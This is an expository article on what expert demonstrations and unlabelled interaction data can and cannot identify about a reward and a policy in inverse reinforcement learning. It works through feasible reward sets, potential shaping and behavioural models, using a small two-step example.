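# What expert demonstrations and unlabelled interaction data can reveal about a reward and a policy

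## What is observed, what is hidden, and what does identifying mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, which is a number attached to each step of a task, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, no designer can write down the reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to state exactly how a driver should trade one goal against another. A good driver can still show a learner how to drive. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds cases from economics, such as workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments, where the analyst has a log of decisions but never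 sees the payoff behind them.

Expert demonstrations are usually scarce, while other records from the same environment may be plentiful. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that has a handful of trajectories from an expert driver and recordings of many other drivers whose skill nobody has assessed. Neither kind of record contains the reward. How much a learner can infer from both about the expert's reward and policy depends partly on the amount of data and partly on gaps that no amount of data would close.

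### Origins

The question of whether behaviour can determine a reward is older than the name IRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. Economists took up similar questions about utility functions in the 1970s. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with recognising that the modern version of the problem is ill-posed, because many rewards fit even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour. The simplest example is a constant reward, which makes every way of acting equally good and so is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

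Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They called the existence of so many such rewards "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing one, favouring a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from other behaviour as sharply as possible. Two of their three algorithms assume we know what the expert does in every state. The third works from a finite set of trajectories, which they considered the more realistic case.

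Methods that add a second dataset appeared about a decade later. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) cites 2011 work by Boularias and colleagues as using an extra dataset from a policy other than the expert's. In 2012, Valko and colleagues proposed a semi-supervised method. According to Audiffren and colleagues, its inventors regarded it as a proof of concept because it had no stopping rule. Audiffren's group proposed the algorithm MESSI to fix the method's faults. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to simulated robots with a method called ORIL.

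### The task in symbols

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task. It has states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′. It also has a reward r(s, a) and either a horizon, after which the episode stops, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probability depends only on the current state and action. Audiffren and his co-authors define the reward on states alone, while *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets it depend on the next state as well. This choice affects which rewards an observer can tell apart.

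A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ = 1 means no discounting. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The occupancy d(s, a) of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with a visit at time t weighted by γᵗ. Kang multiplies the total by 1 − γ so that the occupancies sum to one, as do Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Apart from that constant, the expected return is

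Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

The formula separates the reward from everything about behaviour. Not every table of visit frequencies is possible, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, and the dynamics determine where it arrives.

### A two-step environment

A very small environment is enough to show most of the difficulties. From a start state, the action "left" leads to a state G and the action "right" leads to a state L. Each of these yields one last reward, with nothing further to choose, and the episode ends. There is no discounting. The expert goes left. The true reward, which the learner never sees, is reward A:

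| State | Action | What follows | Reward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | G | 0 |
| Start | right | L | 0.5 |
| G | no choice | end | 1 |
| L | no choice | end | 0 |

Going left returns 0 + 1 = 1 and going right returns 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Going right gives the larger immediate reward but the smaller total, so an observer who assumed the expert was maximizing immediate reward would misread the choice. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

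The expert's occupancy is one visit to the pair (start, left), one to G, and none elsewhere. A learner that goes left nine times in ten has occupancy 0.9 on each of those two and 0.1 on the right-hand route. Its expected return is 0.95. Its imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the true reward, is 0.05. The learner cannot compute this gap because the calculation needs reward A.

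### The two datasets

Demonstrations are trajectories from the expert's policy, with states and actions but no rewards. Unlabelled interaction data are trajectories from a behaviour policy, or a mixture of several, acting under the same dynamics. Lazzati and colleagues use the demonstrations to learn which states the expert reaches and what the expert does there, and the other trajectories to learn where actions lead. They assume that in every state the expert reaches, the behaviour policy takes the expert's action at least some of the time.

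In the two-step environment, every demonstration is "start, left, G". A learner with only these demonstrations would know that an action called "right" exists but not where it leads. A single unlabelled trajectory through L shows where it leads. This trajectory adds to the data's coverage, which is the set of state-action pairs the data contains and how often each one appears.

The unlabelled set can be much larger than the set of demonstrations. For each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, Żołna and colleagues had 8,000 episodes, of which between 161 and 298 served as demonstrations. For a swimming fish, they had one demonstration among 200 episodes. They built these datasets from logs that contained rewards. On the arm tasks, about a quarter of the episodes were successful. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, and the rest of the episodes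 went into the unlabelled set. Most of the successful episodes were therefore in the unlabelled set, and once the experimenters discarded the rewards, nothing distinguished them from the failures.

### What "unlabelled" leaves out

"Unlabelled" can mean that data lack rewards, quality labels or actions, and authors do not always distinguish these meanings. Here it always means that the rewards are missing. The demonstrations also lack rewards, but the learner knows that an expert was acting.

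The data usually has no quality labels either. Żołna and colleagues include "mixed and unknown quality" in their definition of unlabelled experience. In Audiffren and colleagues' setting, the extra trajectories may come from the expert, other experts, near-experts, agents with different rewards, or noise. They reject treating the data as a mixture of expert and non-expert classes, arguing that knowing every trajectory's class would still not make the problem ordinary supervised learning.

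Data without rewards can still indicate how good the demonstrated behaviour is. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator a declared number ε, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible. For someone who always goes right in the two-step environment, the shortfall under reward A is 0.5. Knowing ε constrains the reward in a way that the trajectory alone does not, but only once the scale of the reward is fixed, since doubling every reward doubles the shortfall. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one.

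Actions may also be missing from the record, as in a video of someone else at work. Audiffren et al. note that their method can use states alone. Missing actions matter more for learning dynamics. A learner who already knows the environment can infer from the record "start, L" that the agent went right, but one who doesn't know it cannot use that record to find out where "right" leads. Unlabelled interaction data include actions unless a particular work removes them.

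### Identification and estimation

Cao and colleagues show what a learner could find by counting if the recording never stopped. The fraction of visits to state s in which the expert takes action a would converge to π(a | s), provided the expert keeps returning to s. The fraction of times that action a in state s leads to s′ would converge to P(s′ | s, a), provided that state-action pair keeps occurring. Estimation concerns how close a learner gets to these limits with the data it has, while identification concerns what would remain unknown even if the learner reached them.

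Kang addresses identification first because, if two rewards lead to the same expert policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator can use those trajectories to tell the rewards apart.

Estimation adds its own difficulties, which differ between the two datasets. Lazzati and colleagues study a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state at the same stage, so a single visit shows the expert's choice. The number of demonstrations their guarantee requires depends on how rare the expert's rarest state is, but not on how much accuracy the learner demands. The number of behaviour trajectories grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, because the learner has to estimate transition probabilities from counts. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this kind of guarantee with identifiability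 results, which mainly describe the set of compatible rewards.

Skalse and colleagues define identification using a function f that takes a reward and returns the unlimited data it would generate. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable when f(R₁) = f(R₂). A reward is identifiable if no other reward produces the same data. It is identifiable up to a class of changes if the rewards that produce the same data are exactly those that can be reached from it by such changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping, which adds to a reward the change in some function of the state, and up to arbitrary changes on state-action pairs the expert never visits.

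The function f includes a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. Under reward A, an exactly optimal expert always goes left. A soft-optimal expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, which is larger when probability is spread more evenly over actions, so it picks better actions with higher probability. With a bonus of weight one, it goes left with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰·⁵), about 62 per cent. The two experts have the same reward but produce quite different demonstrations, so a learner with the wrong behavioural model will draw the wrong conclusion even from perfect data.

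The policy is easier to identify than the reward. In the states an expert visits, unlimited demonstrations determine the expert's policy without any behavioural model. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action from the state, uses only demonstrations. Demonstrations do not determine the policy in states the expert never visits. Identifying the reward requires a further inference. Cao and colleagues explain that a learner can imitate the expert in an unchanged environment without knowing the specific reward, but may need the reward to predict what the expert would do in a changed environment.

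An ambiguous reward can also be good enough. Skalse and colleagues introduce a second function, g, which maps a reward to what the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. If every pair of rewards with f(R₁) = f(R₂) also has g(R₁) = g(R₂), the ambiguity does no harm for that purpose. It may still be harmful for a different one.

### The feasible reward set

For an exactly optimal expert, the rewards that remain possible form the feasible reward set: all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the two-step environment a reward belongs to the set when

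r(start, left) + r(G) ≥ r(start, right) + r(L).

This single inequality on four numbers excludes some candidate rewards but leaves infinitely many. Reward A qualifies, since 1 is at least 0.5. So do reward A doubled and a reward of 1 for the action "left" and 0 for everything else. A reward of zero everywhere also qualifies, because both actions return 0. If the value at L in reward A rose from 0 to 0.6, going right would return 1.1 and the reward would no longer qualify.

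In the general case too, the expert's occupancy must earn at least as much reward as every other occupancy that the dynamics permit. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the reward. After fixing the reward's scale, Kim and colleagues use this linearity to describe the set of rewards that satisfy every inequality as a polytope, a region with flat sides.

According to Lazzati and colleagues, Metelli and colleagues used a stricter definition in 2021, which required the expert's action to be best in every state, including states the expert never reaches. If L offered two exits, that definition would depend on which exit the expert would take from L, and demonstrations from an expert who always goes left would not show this. Lazzati's group require only that the expert's policy achieve the highest expected return from the starting distribution, which allows every reward the stricter definition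 allows and possibly more. Their definition needs the expert's policy only in the states the expert reaches. It still needs the dynamics along the routes the expert declined, because the right-hand side of the inequality is the return from going right, and a learner who has never seen what follows that action does not know which final reward to put there.

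## What stays hidden about the reward when the expert's policy is fully known?

At most, trajectories can show a learner where every action leads, including actions the expert does not take, and how likely the expert is to take each action in each state. Many rewards would still fit this information. How many depends on the behavioural model, and an exactly optimal expert leaves more of them possible than an expert who sometimes takes a worse action.

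### An exactly optimal expert

Besides the zero reward, which fits any expert, Cao and colleagues describe a less trivial family of rewards that only restate the policy: they are positive when the agent does what the expert would do and zero otherwise. They let the positive value vary freely between states, which is slightly too permissive. If the expert's action earned 1 in one state and 1,000 in another, a detour to the second state could be worth more than following the expert. If the value is the same in every state, the expert's policy is always optimal, because no policy can do better than collect that value at every step.

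Skalse and colleagues consider an optimal expert who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. This assumption rules out the zero reward in most cases. If left and right were equally good in the two-step environment, this expert would sometimes go right, so an expert who never does must get strictly more from going left. The condition for the feasible reward set therefore changes from "at least as large" to "larger".

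For this kind of expert, Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit. Rearranged slightly, their condition is that for some function Ψ of the state

r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s′)] − c(s, a),

where E[Ψ(s′)] is the average of Ψ over the states that action a can lead to, and c(s, a) is zero for the actions the expert takes and positive for all others. Ψ serves as the value function, which is the best expected return obtainable from each state onwards. The term c(s, a) is the cost of a mistake: the return an agent loses by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards.

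The expert's policy shows which actions cost nothing, but not how large the other costs are or anything about Ψ. Under reward A, going right costs 0.5, but an optimal expert would still always go left if it cost 0.001 or 1,000.

### A soft-optimal expert

An expert who sometimes takes suboptimal actions can reveal how much worse those actions are, provided that worse mistakes are rarer and the learner knows exactly how much rarer. The soft-optimal model specifies this relationship. Its entropy bonus has a weight λ, often called the temperature. When λ is high, the expert spreads its choices widely, and as λ falls towards zero, the expert approaches optimality.

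Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, meaning the expected return from there onwards with the entropy bonuses included. The action value Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever the action leads. The soft-optimal policy and its value are then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

with both sums running over all actions b available in s. Cao and colleagues start from these equations and work backwards from the policy to the reward.

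Taking logarithms of the policy gives

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels, so λ times the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their action values. With reward A and a temperature of one, the expert goes left with probability 0.62 and right with probability 0.38. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.5, which is how much more the left-hand route returns. The policy therefore reveals the difference between any two action values in a state, but not the values themselves, since adding 10 to both values in this example would not change the probabilities.

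Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right except V, and any function of the state could be the value function of an expert with this policy. If we replace V with an arbitrary function v of the state and compute r, the action value under this reward is λ log π(a | s) + v(s). When we insert this into the formula for the soft value, we get v(s) + λ log Σ π(b | s). The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the result is v(s). So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft value for this reward.

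Cao and colleagues then show that no other function satisfies the same equation by looking at the states where the difference between v and the true soft value is largest and smallest. Discounting shrinks the difference at each step into the future, so both extremes must be zero. This proves their theorem that, for a policy that gives every action positive probability, each choice of v yields exactly one reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for it.

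Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 40 numbers. The policy supplies 3 independent probabilities per state, or 30 in all, because the fourth follows from the others. Ten numbers stay free, one for each state, and these are the values of v. In the two-step environment the reward has four numbers and the policy supplies one, which leaves three. Here are three choices of v, all of which produce an expert who goes left 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of one:

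| v(start) | v(G) | v(L) | Reward for left | Reward for right | Reward at G | Reward at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.47 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is reward A. The middle row is a new one, reward B, which is given for the move to the left instead of for being in G.

The bottom row sets v to zero, so the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Every state then has the same future value, so an expert who maximises this reward has no reason to look ahead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it the myopic reward. A myopic reward exists for any policy that gives every action positive probability, so a learner who places no restrictions on the reward can never find such a policy inconsistent with soft optimality. No finite reward, however, would make a soft-optimal expert avoid an action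 entirely. Cao and colleagues point out that one common form of maximum-entropy IRL, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, implicitly assumes a myopic demonstrator.

Under the soft-optimal model, the expert's policy does determine the scale of the reward relative to the temperature. Doubling reward A would widen the gap between the two routes from 0.5 to 1, and the expert would go left 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the temperature as well would return this to 62 per cent, so a learner who doesn't know λ cannot recover the scale either.

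### Potential shaping

Two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy have a simple relation to each other. Call them r₁ and r₂, with value functions v₁ and v₂. Subtracting one reward formula from the other removes the policy term and leaves

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = v₁ − v₂.

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Kang writes Φ with the opposite sign, which gives the same family of rewards.

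Reward B is reward A shaped with a potential of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds G's potential to the reward for moving from the start to G, which rises from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from the reward for leaving G, which falls from 1 to 0. The right-hand route doesn't pass through G, so its rewards stay at 0.5 and 0. Under both rewards, going left returns 1 and going right returns 0.5.

The potentials cancel in the same way along any trajectory. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal, so only the first state's potential is left. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and cannot change which of them is better. Where episodes end, the potential has to be zero at the end, or an agent would gain or lose return depending on where it finished. Adding a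 constant k to every reward in an endless discounted task is also potential shaping, with potential −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. For a soft-optimal expert in one known environment, the derivation above also shows that shaping is the only change to a reward on state-action pairs that leaves the expert's policy unchanged. This does not hold for an exactly optimal expert, because some changes to the costs c(s, a) of the actions the expert avoids also leave its policy unchanged.

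When the reward may also depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues find another ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so an expert would act the same way under either reward. Skalse and colleagues call such changes S′-redistribution. Cao and colleagues avoid the issue by averaging over next states from the start, which loses nothing as long as the dynamics stay fixed.

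Under reward A, the expert goes left to be in G, while under reward B, going left is itself rewarded, whatever happens next. Because going left always leads to G in this environment, no behaviour here could distinguish the two rewards. They would predict different behaviour if going left led somewhere else, so data from several environments can sometimes tell such rewards apart.

### The same model in economics

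Economists reached this result earlier, using a model that looks different. In a dynamic discrete choice model, an agent receives a payoff r(s, a) plus a random shock attached to each action. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and takes the action that is best after including its shock. The analyst sees only the choice. Economists usually draw the shocks independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that simplifies the algebra.

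Kang proves that this agent and the soft-optimal expert generate the same data. The proof compares what each agent does in a single state.

- For the agent with shocks, the probability that action a comes out best is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The average value of the best option is the logarithm of that sum.
- For the agent with an entropy bonus, the best way to spread probability over the actions turns out to be the same formula, and the value it achieves is the same logarithm.

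Each state has the same value in both models, so the models also have the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories. The match is exact when the shocks have unit scale and mean zero and the entropy bonus has weight one. If the shocks have a different mean, all action values shift by the same constant and the policy does not change.

In the two-step environment, the economist's agent always does what is best for it at that moment, and it goes right 38 per cent of the time because that is how often the shocks favour right by more than 0.5. The soft-optimal expert has no hidden shocks to respond to. It also goes right 38 per cent of the time, but it does so because it values variety in its own choices, and it regularly gives up reward as a result. No record of states and actions could show which description is correct.

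Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities cannot identify the payoffs in this model, and that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities differ essentially by a potential. Cao and colleagues published the corresponding result for entropy-regularised MDPs in 2021. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming the payoff of one action in each state, which fixes the potential.

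### Continuous spaces and pairs the expert never visits

The counting argument requires finitely many states and actions. A robot arm has infinitely many of both, since its joint angles and motor commands vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to continuous state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where the reward may change from one step to the next.

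A learner who knows the soft-optimal action probabilities in every state cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, but this is the only ambiguity. A learner who knows only the distribution of trajectories, which is all that unlimited demonstrations provide, also cannot determine the reward for state-action pairs the expert never visits. In a continuous space, "never" means with probability zero.

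Some of these pairs hardly matter. When a steering angle can take any value in a range, an expert has zero probability of choosing exactly 10 degrees, and a huge reward at that single point would not change its behaviour. States that no sequence of actions can reach from the starting states matter more. The learner would need their rewards if an episode began there, but no demonstration can include those states.

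In a given environment, there is one set of state-action pairs that no soft-optimal expert ever visits, whatever its reward. Soft-optimal experts give every available action some probability, so only the starting states and the dynamics determine which pairs they can reach. Watching another soft-optimal expert with a different reward would therefore not reach any of the missing pairs, however long the recording.

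The same work gives a test for whether the learner could detect a change to the reward. It uses the difference h between two rewards, and calculates the total h an agent would collect from each state onwards if it took one action and then followed the expert. If, in each state the expert visits, this total is the same for every action, apart from cases of probability zero, the two rewards produce the same demonstrations. For rewards B and A, h is +1 for going left, −1 at G and zero elsewhere. Going left collects 1 − 1 = 0 and going right collects 0, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish B from A.

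### Restricting what the reward can depend on

A learner can remove ambiguity by assuming a simpler reward, such as a weighted sum of known features like speed and distance to the next car. The learner can then identify the weights unless some combination of features passes the test above. In the two-step environment, suppose the features are "went left" and "was in G". Every trajectory has both or neither, so the policy determines only the sum of their weights. If "was in G" is the only feature, the learner can identify its weight.

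Another common restriction is that the reward depends on the state alone. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can test this assumption. A reward on state-action pairs can explain any policy with positive probabilities, but a state-only reward can explain differences between actions only by where they lead. This gives one equation for each state and action, with only as many unknowns as there are states, so in many environments most policies would violate the equations.

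When a state-only reward fits the expert's policy, another may fit too. Shaping a state-only reward usually makes it depend on the action, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. The shaped reward depends on the state alone only if, in each state, every action leads to the same average potential. So the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have this property.

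For deterministic dynamics, this becomes a condition on links between states, where two states are linked if some third state has an action leading to each of them. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The same condition works for random dynamics if every state has at least as many actions with independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

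An environment in which day states and night states strictly alternate fails the condition, because no state leads to both a day and a night. Adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every night state would not change the agent's behaviour. The agent cannot influence the alternation, so from any given state the changes add up to the same amount whatever it does.

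The two-step environment fails as well. The start state links G and L, but nothing leads to the start state, so no link reaches it. The consequences are mild, since every trajectory collects the start state's reward. Under the state-only assumption, the log-probabilities of the expert's policy still determine the gap between G and L, which comes out as 0.5. The true gap is 1, and the estimate is wrong because Reward A is not state-only: it gives 0.5 for going right. The state-only reward fits the policy perfectly, so the learner would have no sign of the error.

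A deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues consider a task with a fixed number of steps, a known final reward, and a running reward function that is the same at every step. A soft-optimal expert behaves differently as the end approaches because fewer future steps remain to take into account. Comparing late choices with early ones can therefore separate immediate reward from future reward, which is not possible when the policy never changes.

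The method needs an environment where the agent can be in any state at some common time, and where different plans lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. The paper's example has three states, here called X, Y and Z. From X the agent can go to Y or Z, from Y only to X, and from Z only to Y. Over seven steps starting from X, one plan visits the three states 3, 2 and 2 times, another 3, 3 and 1 times, and another 4, 3 and 0 times. None of these lists is a linear combination of the other two, so they provide enough equations to find the reward up to a constant. The two-step environment doesn't provide enough equations, since each of its states can occur at only one time.

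### The behavioural models compared

Besides optimal and soft-optimal experts, Skalse and colleagues analyse the Boltzmann-rational expert. Like the soft-optimal expert, it picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, but it computes those values as though it would act optimally from the next step onwards. A soft-optimal expert accounts for its own later randomness and the entropy bonus that comes with it. In the two-step environment there is nothing to choose after the first step, so the two experts behave identically.

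| Expert | Share of visits in which it goes left under reward A | What the policy implies about the two returns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, any choice among ties | 100% | left is at least as large as right |
| Optimal, takes every best action | 100% | left is larger than right |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1 | 62% | left exceeds right by 0.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 62% | left exceeds right by 0.5 |

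Skalse and colleagues prove that soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies both determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, but the two models can still predict different behaviour for the same reward. Suppose L had two exits, each with zero reward. A Boltzmann-rational expert would ignore the extra choice and still go left 62 per cent of the time. For a soft-optimal expert, the entropy bonus for choosing between the exits would add log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of the right-hand route. That route would then be worth 1.19, against 1 for the left, and the expert would go left only 45 per cent of the time. A learner who assumed this expert was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that going right gives the higher return, which is false under reward A.

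When the learner has the right model, an imperfect expert is more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. Skalse and colleagues observe the same effect when people compare pairs of trajectories, where comparisons with a particular kind of random error reveal more about the reward than comparisons without error. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data, and the same caution applies to experts. The figure of 0.5 in the table depends on the assumed exponential rule as much as on the expert's choices.

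The extra information can let a learner outperform the expert. Shaping and S′-redistribution never change which policies are optimal, so the optimal policy under every reward that fits the soft-optimal expert is to always go left. A learner that optimised any of these rewards would get an average return of 1, compared with the expert's 0.81. It wouldn't need to know the temperature, which affects only the scale of the reward.

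More of the reward stays hidden when the learner has trajectories instead of the full policy. For soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts, the only addition is the reward of unreachable transitions, because these experts eventually try everything they can reach. An optimal expert also leaves reachable states unvisited, which makes the reward much more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can take almost any values, as long as the rewards of the transitions leading into them compensate. For instance, the reward at L could be 10 if the reward for going right were −9.5. The return from going right would still be 0.5, and the expert would still go left every time.

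## What does unlabelled interaction reveal about the reward?

The ambiguity described so far would remain even if the learner knew where every action leads. A learner who has only recordings must first work out where actions lead. Unlabelled interaction data help because they show what happens after actions the expert did not take.

Unlabelled trajectories contain no direct evidence about the reward. Their probability depends on the starting distribution, the behaviour policy and the dynamics. If the learner assumes nothing about what the behaviour policy was trying to achieve, the trajectories are equally likely whether the true reward is some function A, twice A or zero everywhere. If they came from other drivers, for example, and the learner knew that those drivers shared the expert's goals, the trajectories would be evidence about the reward, but they would then be extra demonstrations.

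If the expert is exactly optimal, the feasible reward set depends only on the expert's policy and the dynamics. Recording more trajectories changes neither, so it can help the learner work out which rewards belong to the set but cannot make the set smaller.

### Certain, undecided and excluded rewards

Lazzati and colleagues work out what a learner can conclude when the data cover only part of the environment. They first suppose unlimited data, so the learner knows the transition probabilities for every state-action pair the behaviour policy visits, but nothing about the others. Many versions of the dynamics are then consistent with the data, and each version has its own feasible reward set.

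- A reward is certain if it is feasible under every version. The certain rewards form what Lazzati and colleagues call the sub-feasible set.
- A reward is not yet excluded if it is feasible under at least one version. These rewards form the super-feasible set.

Because the true dynamics are one of the versions, the true feasible set contains every certain reward and no reward that the learner has excluded. Rewards that are neither certain nor excluded are undecided.

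Suppose a learner in the two-step environment has only demonstrations, all of them "start, left, G", and knows that the first move always ends in G or L. As far as this learner can tell, "right" might lead to L, to G, or sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. For the expert to be optimal in every version, going left must return at least as much as going right would if "right" led to the better of the two states. A reward is therefore certain when

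r(start, left) + r(G) ≥ r(start, right) + max(r(G), r(L)).

If the maximum is replaced with the minimum, the inequality describes the rewards not yet excluded. The table shows the results of both tests for reward A, its shaped version B, and two rewards that are infeasible under the true dynamics. One of these two, reward C, gives 0 for either move, 0.5 at G and 1 at L. The other gives 1 for going right and 0 for everything else.

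| Reward | Return from left | Return from right if it leads to G | Return from right if it leads to L | Status with demonstrations only | Status after "start, right, L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | undecided | certain |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | certain | certain |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | undecided | excluded |
| 1 for "right" only | 0 | 1 | 1 | excluded | excluded |

With demonstrations alone, the learner can be sure that B fits the expert's choice, but it can't be sure that A, the true reward, does. This is because if "right" led to G, the expert would be missing a return of 1.5 under A. The learner also cannot rule out C, because if both moves led to G, they would be equally good and the expert could choose either.

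A and B differ only by potential shaping, yet one is certain and the other is not, because the effect of shaping depends on the dynamics. Putting a potential of 1 on G adds 1 to the reward of every move that leads there. If "right" led to G, the shaped version of A would give 1.5 for going right, but B gives 0.5. A learner who doesn't know where "right" leads therefore cannot tell that A and B are equivalent.

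If the learner knows that the environment is deterministic, one unlabelled trajectory through L makes A certain and lets the learner exclude C. The certain set, the feasible set and the not-excluded set are then the same, but they still contain infinitely many rewards, including the zero reward.

The skill of whoever produced that trajectory doesn't matter. One recording of someone going right by accident would settle both A and C, which a thousand more recordings of "start, left, G" would leave undecided.

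### Why no method can do better

Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest bounds any method can learn from the two datasets. A second environment could be identical to the first except that "right" leads to G. The expert goes left in both environments. If the behaviour policy does too, the recordings have the same distribution in both, so any method must produce the same outputs equally often. A method that declared A feasible would be correct in the first environment and wrong in the second, and so would a method that excluded C.

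The general proof has the same form. If a reward is not certain, then by definition some dynamics agree with the data but make the reward infeasible. A method that certified the reward would also certify it under those dynamics, where it would be wrong. The same argument applies to excluding rewards, with feasible and infeasible swapped.

The two environments also show why no method can learn the feasible set itself from these data. Suppose a method's estimate were close to the true set more than half the time in each environment. Its estimates have the same distribution in both environments, so in either one they would be close to the first environment's set more than half the time, and to the second's more than half the time. Some estimates would then have to be close to both sets, which is impossible if "close" is strict enough, because the two sets differ.

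Gaps in the data are harmless if they affect only states that no policy can reach, because comparing the expert with an alternative policy never involves those states.

The definition of the feasible set also affects how much a learner can certify. The stricter definition requires the expert's action to be best even in states the expert never reaches. Under this definition, a learner can be certain that a reward is feasible only if the reward makes every action in those states equally good, whatever the dynamics, because any of those actions might be the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues show that hardly any rewards meet this condition if the behaviour policy misses at least one state at every stage. The few that do give the same amount for the expert's action in every state the expert visits at a given stage, except the first stage, where the amount can depend on the starting state.

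### What an expert's demonstrations can establish alone

A learner with only a deterministic expert's demonstrations can always find at least one certain reward, because giving 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert's actions optimal under any dynamics. Lazzati and colleagues prove that all certain rewards in this setting give at least as much immediate reward for the expert's action as for any other in every state the expert visits (their Proposition 8.1).

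One unfavourable version of the dynamics is enough for the proof. The demonstrations show the expert taking action e in state s, but never show where another action a leads. They are therefore consistent with a version in which a leads to the same next states as e with the same probabilities. In this version, the future is worth the same after either action, so the expert's choice can be optimal only if r(s, e) ≥ r(s, a). A reward is certain only if it is feasible in every version, including this one, so it must satisfy this inequality.

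Lazzati and colleagues use a version that is even worse for the expert, in which a leads to the most valuable next state. This gives a stronger condition. The immediate reward for the expert's action e must exceed the immediate reward for a by at least the value of the best next state minus the average value of the states that e leads to. In the two-step environment, a reward that gave 0 at G and 1 at L would have to give at least 1 more for going left than for going right.

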